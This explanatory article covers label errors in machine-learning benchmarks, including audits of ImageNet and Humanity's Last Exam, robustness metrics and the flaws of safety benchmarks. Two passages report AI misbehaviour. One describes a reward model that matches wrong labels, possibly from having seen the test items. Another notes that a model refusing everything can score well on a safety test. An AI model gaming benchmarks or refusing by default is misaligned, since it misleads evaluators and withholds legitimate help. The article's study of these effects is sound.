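Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive for Northcutt and colleagues, since two of their ten datasets contain millions of items. They used a classifier's predictions to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong, then paid crowd workers to check them. Five workers looked at each item and decided whether it matched the recorded label, the label the classifier predicted, both or neither. The recorded label counted as wrong unless at least three workers chose it alone. On average, 51% of the suspicious labels were wrong.

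| Test set | Contents | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 categories | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos, 256 categories | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 3.90% |
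| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 categories | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50.4 million | 10.12% |

Simple and carefully curated sets had the fewest errors. QuickDraw comes from an online game in which players draw a given object, and some of the drawings are unfinished or show something else.

The average of 3.3% is a lower bound, because the crowd workers reviewed only labels that the classifier had flagged as likely errors. To estimate how many errors this missed, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, taking about a minute per image where the crowd workers had taken five seconds. They judged 16% of these labels wrong, which raises the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. The other nine figures are probably too low as well, though not necessarily by the same factor.

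### The best models do worst on the mislabelled images

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking unchanged, but greatly changed the ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, came first when scored by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. NASNet predicted the original, wrong label for 19.6% of the images and the corrected label for 66.3%, compared with 6.5% and 82.4% for ResNet-18.

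Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the labellers' mistakes. ImageNet's training and test images were labelled by the same process, so they are likely to contain the same confusions. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, give the example of a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical to non-experts. If the training set also contains sidewinders labelled as vipers, a large network can learn which photos tend to get the wrong name and score higher on the test by repeating the error. A smaller network may learn only the broad difference between the species. Researchers may have added to the effect by choosing, year after year, the designs that scored best on the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

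The study's method may also have exaggerated the reversal. A ResNet-50 classifier picked out the suspicious images, and the corrected label was always the alternative it ranked highest, so networks that tend to give the same labels as ResNet-50 had an advantage. Network size explains the results only partly. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came 2nd and 28th by the corrected labels, while two versions of SqueezeNet, among the smallest networks in the test, came 32nd and 33rd. The study also reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, based on only 18 images.

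A newer study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of these problems. Trained annotators relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images from scratch. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, ranked first of 13 models overall, both before and after the correction. But it ranked 12th on 1,894 images that showed a single object and had the wrong label. InternVL3.5, a general-purpose model for images and text that ranked 11th overall, came first on these images. Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters and is far larger than EVA-02, came third. How much a model has learned from the benchmark's own labels therefore seems to matter more than its size.

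The correction also changed the gaps between models. GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points under the original labels and by 7.7 under the new ones. The gap narrowed partly because the new scoring is more generous and accepts any of the objects in a picture. The annotators could also see another model's suggestions, which may have influenced their choices.

### When can wrong labels reverse a ranking?

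Suppose that a share *e* of the labels in a test is wrong. A model gets a share *a* of the correctly labelled items right. On the mislabelled items, it repeats the wrong label in a share *w* of cases and gives the true answer in a share *c*. Then:

observed accuracy = (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·*w*

true accuracy = (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·*c*

Suppose each item has one true answer and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong. If a model gives the wrong label on a share *w* of the mislabeled items and the true answer on a share *c*, its measured score minus its true accuracy is *e*·(*w* − *c*). Wrong labels can therefore raise or lower a model's score by at most *e*, and change the gap between two models by at most 2*e*. A model that leads by more than 2*e* would still lead if the labels were corrected.

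For example, a test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them (*e* = 5%). Model A gets 860 of the other 950 questions right, and model B gets 850. On the 50 questions with a wrong key, A gives the key's wrong answer 30 times and the true answer 10 times, while B gives the key's wrong answer 10 times and the true answer 35 times.

| | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
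| Model A | 860 + 30 = 890 (89.0%) | 860 + 10 = 870 (87.0%) |
| Model B | 850 + 10 = 860 (86.0%) | 850 + 35 = 885 (88.5%) |

A scores higher than B on the published key, but B is the better model. Now take a model C with an observed score of 78.0%, 11 points behind A. In the worst case for A, its answers matched all 50 wrong labels and C answered all 50 of those questions correctly. A's true score would then be 84.0% and C's 83.0%, so correcting the labels cannot put C ahead of A.

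The formula also explains why ImageNet's overall ranking held. After Northcutt and colleagues removed images without an agreed label, 2.9% of the remaining test labels were wrong. With the values of *w* and *c* given above, these errors exaggerate NASNet's lead over ResNet-18 by only about 0.9 points.

To simulate a noisier benchmark, they kept all the mislabelled images and removed more and more of the others. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 in true accuracy once mislabelled images make up 9% of the test. This figure looks too low. ResNet-18 led the better version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, so the two could tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 were less than one point ahead on the other images. The PyTorch library's published accuracies for the two networks are about six points apart, which would put the tie near 40%. They may have used the weaker version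 of ResNet-50. Either way, which model wins depends on the share of mislabelled images, and a company that tests models on its own hastily labelled data has more reason to worry than ImageNet's users do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Developers often cite HLE scores as evidence of how well their models reason. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked the whole exam in two stages.

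In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts reviewed all the evidence. Only 668 questions passed without changes. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired what they could without changing what a question was meant to test, and a final reviewer chose or combined their versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, partly because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

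They then tested eight models on the original and corrected exams, using only questions without images. These are the percentages of correct answers for the seven models with detailed results. "Revised questions" had a change to the question or the official answer.

| Model | All questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
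| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report that the corrections raised the models' scores by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. The overall ranking stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. Its overall gap with Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The models' stated confidence also matched their results better after the correction.

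Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but fewer than 73% of the official answers were wrong, because many revisions affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. The score gains in the table suggest that about a quarter of the questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that was serious enough to correct. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions with these faults and 10.0 on the whole exam, so if nothing else changed, those questions make up 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

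The gains may be somewhat too large, because the audit used language models to direct experts to official answers that differed from the models' answers, and to suggest repairs. Experts were more likely to miss a wrong official answer if the models had made the same mistake.

HLE probably has so many errors because its makers wanted questions that the best models could not answer, and models also fail questions whose official answer is wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. About 11% of all ImageNet labels are wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images for which none of the 66 tested classifiers matched the label. Only 11% of those images showed a single, correctly labelled object that every classifier failed to recognise, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would want.

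### Ordinary exams for language models

Benchmarks that do not select for difficulty have fewer errors. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years the standard test of a language model's general knowledge. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. The subjects with the most errors had enough of them to change how models ranked. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites that estimate and adds an audit of 15 Arabic test sets, which removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one. Translated tests were especially prone to errors, because translation can change which answer is correct.

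*KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports a similar average for seven English question sets, with errors in 221 of 4,308 answers, or 5.1%. More than half of the errors were in the Web Questions set, where 13.4% of answers were wrong. Many of its questions are vague or have answers that go out of date. A set of reasoning problems had an error rate of 0.1%. Language models confirmed the corrections to these answers, so the figures are less certain than those from human experts.

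Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong official answers in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. They treated an official answer as suspicious if stronger models gave a different answer more often than weaker ones did. Of 874 suspicious items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that between 6% and 7% of the items they analysed are faulty. Some of the errors were copied from older benchmarks such as GSM8K. They, too, used a language model to make the final decision about which labels were wrong.

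Four of the benchmarks test reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. Land and Bikel also found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the mislabelled items, while similar models did so on 38%. Agreeing with the wrong labels raised its score. The test items or close variants of them may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

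Not every strong model follows the errors in this way. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Its audit reviewed 363 suspicious labels and corrected 211. On those 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5 after the correction, so it had mostly been right already. The leading systems in this test are within a point of one another, close enough that, by the formula, even a few wrong labels can decide the winner.

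Badly written questions can affect rankings even when the official answers are right. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against rules teachers follow when writing exams, such as avoiding vague wording. When they removed every question that broke two or more rules, some of the ten models they tested moved by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from third to first. It rose only to second on random samples of the same size, so the flaws account for part of the change.

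They also found that fixing a benchmark can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with additional wrong options written by a language model. They estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

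### Clear mistakes and questions with no single right answer

Much of the disagreement about error rates comes from labels that are correct but incomplete, such as "mouse" for a photo of a desk and a computer mouse. Northcutt and colleagues counted such a label as an error if most of the workers who checked it saw both objects. Of the 2,916 errors they found in ImageNet, 1,428 were clear mistakes for which the workers agreed on a better label. Another 597 images showed both objects, 293 showed neither, and the workers reached no majority on the remaining 598. In the film reviews, they reached no majority on 552 of the 725 supposed errors. Those labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a stranger who reads only the text is not obviously a better judge.

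In later relabellings of ImageNet, a label counts as correct if the object it names is anywhere in the picture. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. In ReaL, a 2020 relabelling, people accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo calculated its error rate.

| Audit of ImageNet | Wrong labels | Is a label wrong if another object is also present? |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers, suspicious labels only | 5.8% | Yes |
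| Northcutt and colleagues, including the expert review | about 20% | Yes |
| ReaL | 15.7% | No |
| Volkov and colleagues | about 12% | No |

Most of the gap between 20% and 12% comes from how an error is defined. In the expert review, more than half of the errors among the unsuspicious labels involved images that showed both objects. Without those images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%. The 12% from Volkov and colleagues includes 3.8% of images that contain nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

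But even auditors who use the same definition disagree about individual images. Guo found that 14% of ImageNet's labels are wrong according to either ReaL or the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, but not both. Given their error rates, this means that only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both, while about 20% are wrong according to at least one.

HLE has the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had several defensible answers. One requires an assumption about how many load cycles a material should survive. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. These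 rates cover different subjects, so they are compatible with each other and with the overall estimate of a quarter. Auditors also differ in how readily they reach a verdict. Zhai and colleagues reached no verdict on about two thirds of the physics questions that failed their first check.

Some of Zhai and colleagues' corrections are also debatable. One question is about a method in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could defend the original.

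Judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better vary even more. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between such replies, with three language models as judges. One judge confirmed 191 errors in the test set, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The error count therefore varies by a factor of five depending on how many judges must agree.

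How researchers treat doubtful labels can also change a model's score more than correcting them does. Guo rescored the half of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, that comes from ImageNet. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when both old and new labels counted as correct. On the images that had new labels, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3% when only those labels counted. This stricter scoring moved each of the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

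## What do wrong labels do to claims of robustness and reliability?

A few wrong labels rarely change which model ranks first on a benchmark, but they do more damage to claims that a model withstands attacks or almost never fails. Wrong training labels can make a model easier to attack. An attack can also change a test image so much that its label is no longer correct. Noise in how researchers choose new test images can also look like a loss of robustness. One published drop of about 12 percentage points shrank to less than 4 when other researchers corrected for this noise.

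### Robust accuracy and certified radius

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. Robust accuracy measures how well the classifier withstands this:

robust accuracy = share of test images *x* with label *y* for which *f*(*z*) = *y* for every *z* within distance *ε* of *x*

*z* is an altered version of the image, and *f*(*z*) is the label the classifier assigns to it. On CIFAR-10's small photos, the usual limit *ε* lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Testers can't try every altered version, so they run several attack programs and count the images on which all of them fail, though a better attack could lower that count.

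A certified radius is a distance from an image within which the classifier's answer provably cannot change. If the winning category's score leads every other score by at least *g*, and that lead shrinks by at most *L* per unit of distance from the image, the answer stays the same within a distance of *g*/*L*. This calculation does not use the label, so a classifier can have a large certified radius around a wrong answer. Labels matter only for certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the classifier matches the label and has a radius of at least a chosen size.

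With either kind of accuracy, a correct and stable answer counts as a failure if the test label is wrong. As with ordinary accuracy, this direct effect is no larger than the share of wrong labels (about half a percent for CIFAR-10, by Northcutt and colleagues' estimate), but the indirect effects can be much larger.

### Wrong labels that a model memorises

Large networks can fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new images, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argued in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it stops being benign when someone attacks the model. To fit a cat photo labelled "dog", a network has to classify that exact image as a dog. New photos seldom match it, so test accuracy hardly suffers. But an attacker can take a similar cat photo that the network classifies correctly and alter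 it to be more like the mislabelled one until the classification changes.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that wrong training labels must make a classifier vulnerable to attack under certain assumptions. They assumed that the images lie in a limited number of clusters, each belonging to a single category, that every training label has the same independent chance of being wrong, and that the classifier fits all the training labels. With enough training data, every cluster then contains at least one mislabelled example, which the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who can move an image by the width of a cluster can always reach that example.

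For example, if images fall into 100 equally common clusters and 1% of the training labels are wrong, then by their formula 76,000 training images are enough to make every cluster vulnerable with 95% probability. Each cluster then has about 760 training images, of which seven or eight are mislabelled on average, and a given cluster has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having none. So mislabelling 1% of the training images could expose every image to attack while ordinary test accuracy stayed close to 100%.

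Their experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits fit this account. As they replaced more training labels with random ones, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary error rose much more slowly. In a simplified version with two digits, most successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples.

Adversarial training, a common defence, trains the network on attacked images. Sanyal and colleagues tried it on MNIST after giving 15% of the training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of MNIST's training set is several thousand images, so the network must still have learned most of the wrong labels. Adversarial training also cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from an unusual one with the right label, and tends to fit neither.

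It is unclear whether real photos form clusters of a single category. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a similar result without that assumption, but by their rough calculation the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to explain an effect that experiments on MNIST show with 50,000. They also proved that the theorem cannot be much improved without further assumptions, because a classifier could in principle confine the effect of each wrong label to a tiny region. Real networks evidently do not, and Paleka and Sanyal suspect this is because the networks' outputs change too smoothly, so one wrong label affects a wider area.

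They also trained one network on CIFAR-10 labels from crowd workers, about 9% of which were wrong, and another on labels with the same share of random errors. The network with the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the one with random errors was less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images around them for an attacker to exploit. This is the reverse of NGSIM, where systematic errors were more troublesome than random ones. Experiments that scramble labels at random therefore probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

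Later theory supports the basic mechanism. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can greatly increase the error under attack even when the true relationship between inputs and labels is robust. However, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained without label noise are also vulnerable, and suggest that the boundaries these networks draw between categories are too simple.

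### When the attack changes what the image shows

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that a small change to an image does not change its true category. A limit on the size of the change, like the one-metre limit in the attacks on trajectory prediction, cannot guarantee this.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the assumption on CIFAR-10. Their best classifier correctly classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images and 73.71% of the attacked ones, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong. The published figures imply that the people got only about 64% of these right. Some images were no longer recognisable, and others clearly showed a different animal.

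Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters recognised the original category, or if one rater recognised it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the classifier and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer.

| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

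A classifier that scored 100% on this test would have to name objects that people can no longer see. The same study predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to the human estimate, however much computing power anyone used. It based this prediction on how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data.

Removing the invalid images raises the scores of both the classifier and people by about six points, so the classifier remains 17 points behind. The invalid images make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain why the classifier is so much more fragile than a person.

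The exact figures are uncertain. The estimates of human performance are upper limits because they count all 7,371 images that the classifier got right as ones people would have recognised. The raters also failed on more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their unaltered form, so some of the "invalid" images were probably hard before the attack. The team looked for invalid images only among those the classifier got wrong. If 300 of the images it got right were also invalid, removing them would lower its score from 79.5% to 78.8%.

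Deleting the same 727 images from the benchmark may not help much with other classifiers, because an attack alters each image differently depending on the classifier it targets. Bartoldson and colleagues instead call for attacks that keep the image valid. They also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in adversarial training create invalid images. If so, the defence adds wrong labels to the training data.

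### A new test set that was harder than intended

Researchers can also test robustness with new images instead of altered ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

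Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not cope with slightly harder images. They thought it unlikely that years of competition had produced models that suited the old test images in particular, because the ranking of the models barely changed and each additional point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

They had tried to make the new images equally hard. Crowd workers saw a category name and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that belonged to the category. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, which indicates how easily people recognise it. Recht and colleagues measured this for some of the original images, where it averaged 0.71, and picked new images with a similar distribution. They also made two easier sets from the same pool of candidates:

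| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore depended heavily on a quantity that Recht and colleagues had estimated from only about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in these estimates made the new set harder than the old one, even if the noise averaged zero.

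Suppose workers select a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time. An unfiltered pool of candidates has 100 clear images and 900 unclear ones, while an already filtered set has 900 clear and 100 unclear. If ten workers judge each image, the images that exactly eight of them select will include about 19 clear and 40 unclear ones in the pool, but about 174 clear and only 4 unclear ones in the filtered set. All of these images have a measured selection frequency of 0.8, so anyone who uses that figure to match images in the filtered set with replacements from the pool will replace mostly clear images with mostly unclear ones. The cause is the same as in Grellety and Golden's malnutrition surveys.

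Engstrom and colleagues also give a formula for the effect. In their simplified model, a share *n*/(*n* + *k*) of a set matched with *n* workers per image has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the remaining *k*/(*n* + *k*) resembles the unfiltered pool. The value of *k* depends on how spread out the true frequencies are. If *k* is 4, the share resembling the pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

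They then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 new workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had scored slightly higher in the first measurement, now scored clearly lower. Stricter screening of the workers may explain why both figures rose, but it cannot explain the bias, which also appears in Recht and colleagues' own raw data. There, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 with five workers per image instead of ten.

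To correct the drop, Engstrom and colleagues gave more weight to the new images with high selection frequencies, so that the two sets matched:

| Method | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Also extrapolating to an unlimited number of workers | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

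The extrapolation is similar to the SIMEX correction in the robotaxi study, but it leaves out workers instead of adding noise. The last method estimates the true frequencies directly and gives the paper's main result. That result could still be too high, because the model ignores differences between generous and strict workers.

This is the clearest case of researchers revising a published robustness figure because of a fault in the reference data. The choice of images accounted for about 8 points of the nearly 12-point drop in accuracy. The correction also lowered the slope between old and new scores from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), which weakened the finding that gains on the old set came with even larger gains on the new one. A smaller drop remained, and old and new scores were still closely related. The reanalysis supports Recht and colleagues' earlier warning that accuracy was sensitive to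 details of how people clean the data.

The original concern has some support from a 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues, in which people classified the new images as well as the old ones. If that result holds, the models still have a weakness that people lack, whatever made the new set harder. This is a good reason not to dismiss the drop altogether, but it doesn't make the original figure a valid measure of how models perform on equally difficult new images.

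*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) later relabelled the new set and found that 48% of the images have two or more valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such images, which are more common in the new set than in the old. This explanation may overlap with Engstrom's, because workers may also be less likely to select an image with several objects. The two effects therefore cannot simply be added.

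Some of the labels are also plainly wrong. Guo tested 36 models on the new images that other classifiers had found hardest. The models matched the label on 23% of these images, but on 45% of the subset whose labels Guo could verify. Images with wrong labels accounted for 49% of the models' errors. Volkov and colleagues also report that ImageNet's faults carry over into test sets derived from it.

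### Why a noisy test cannot measure rare failures

A reliability claim is about how often a system fails in ordinary use, without an attacker. Suppose a company wants to show that its model fails on only 1 question in 1,000. Its test has 10,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 3% of them. The model really fails on about 10 of the 9,700 questions with a correct key. It answers the other 300 correctly, but the test counts those answers as failures. The test therefore shows about 310 failures, or 3.1%.

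Wrong labels can make a worse model look better. If a model fails on 97 of the 9,700 correctly labelled questions and repeats the wrong answer in the key on 200 of the other 300, the test shows 197 failures, but the model has made at least 297. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) similarly warns that something has gone wrong if someone infers that a model is 99% accurate from labels of which 5% are wrong. To score 99% on such a test, a model has to repeat at least four fifths of the wrong labels.

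The company would do better to check the 310 apparent failures by hand than to subtract the 3%. If it estimated that share by checking 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the estimate would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, five times the failure rate the company wants to measure.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks for errors, mostly tests of simple mathematics, logic and reading. Developers had largely stopped using such tests because models scored around 95% and people assumed the remaining errors were due to bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One of the removed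 questions was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

For eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, bad questions or answers had caused most of the models' apparent errors. But many real failures remained:

| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
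| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

In GSM8K, 27 of the 300 sampled questions were faulty, but on average the models gave the official answer to about 22 of these and were marked wrong on only about 5. They may have interpreted ambiguous questions as the benchmark's makers did, or seen the answers in training. Subtracting the 9% of faulty questions from the models' error rate would have given a negative rate of real failures.

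Some of the remaining failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked out correctly that a school needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. A developer who attributed the last few percent of errors to bad labels would have missed these faults.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform, but the limits of the method still apply. Each cleaned set has between 100 and 274 questions. A model that answers 200 questions without an error could still fail on up to 1.5% of similar questions, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, it would need to answer about 3,000 without an error. The fifteen cleaned sets have exactly 3,000 questions in total, and the top-ranked model, OpenAI's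 o1, made 23 errors on them.

Vendrow and colleagues could also have missed faulty questions on which every model agreed with the official answer. If that answer was wrong, the cleaned benchmark still counts the models' shared error as correct. Because they removed ambiguous questions, their results describe how reliably models answer clear ones. A customer who asks a chatbot a vague question about an insurance policy may well get a less reliable answer.

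## How do flawed test items distort safety evaluations of language models?

Flawed items in a test of how a model behaves can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, most flawed items lower the score, and developers may cite a low score as a reason to release the model. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's score on a test of software repair rose from 16% to 33.2% after reviewers removed doubtful tasks.

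### Behaviour and capability

A behaviour test puts a model in a situation and records what it does, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. A capability test sets a task, such as breaking into a computer, and records whether the model succeeds.

Behaviour tests depend on judging whether a request is harmful and whether a reply helps with it, and those judgements can be wrong in either direction. If a test labels a harmless question as harmful, a model that answers it loses points, while a model that refuses everything does not. If the judge overlooks a harmful reply, the model looks safer than it is.

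Behaviour tests and capability tests are also hard to keep apart. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a score based only on "refused" or "answered" cannot distinguish a safe model from an overcautious, incapable or confused one. A model can pass a behaviour test because it is unable to do the harmful thing, or fail a capability test only because it refuses to try.

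### A safety benchmark that image size can solve

Some requests are harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, a user might ask for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains while standing above a rail yard or on the track. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits six benchmarks that test whether models recognise such dangers from a picture.

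The chat part of MSSBench, a safety benchmark, has 600 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same request, but one scene is safe and the other is not. Barrios and Barrios found that a rule based only on image dimensions, which calls a scene unsafe if the longer side exceeds 640 pixels, labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 74.2% of cases. The rule works because the safe pictures came from COCO, a standard photo collection, and the unsafe ones came from the web, where images are often larger.

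The size rule is a leak rather than a label error, since it would work just as well if every label were correct. The models probably didn't exploit it much. When Barrios and Barrios put every image on a same-sized canvas, the two open models that had been best at telling the scenes apart did almost as well as before. Five of the commercial models also showed no clear loss of accuracy on the 212 cases where the size rule fails. Still, a score of 82% on the original benchmark is weak evidence that a model understands the scenes. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected set of 88 pairs, on which the size rule is right exactly half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.0% on it and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 71.0%.

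Most of the other faults they found are also faults of design:

| Benchmark | Finding | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, chat | Image size predicts 82.3% of the labels | Leak through the image files |
| MSSBench, chat | A reviewer saw danger in only 4 of 20 "offensive" scenes labelled unsafe | Possible label errors |
| MSSBench, simulated scenes | 14 open models are near chance when both requests in a pair are identical | Wording of the request helps to give away the answer |
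| MOSSBench | All 300 items in one part are safe, and all 244 in the other are unsafe | Membership of a part determines the label |
| HoliSafe | Without the picture, one model rates a random unsafe request as riskier than a random safe one 91% of the time | Wording of the request gives away the answer |
| VSCBench | No such cue | None found |

The evidence of wrong labels is weak. MSSBench has 134 pairs in its "offensive" category. If one reviewer's verdicts on 20 scenes held for all of them, about 107 of the 1,200 labels (9%) would be wrong, but Barrios and Barrios call the check too small to estimate label noise. A scene can also be offensive without being dangerous, so the reviewer and the benchmark's makers may have meant different things by "unsafe". Any wrong "unsafe" labels would penalise models that correctly classify those scenes as safe and reward models that classify every scene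 as unsafe.

I would worry more about a fault that correct labels cannot fix.

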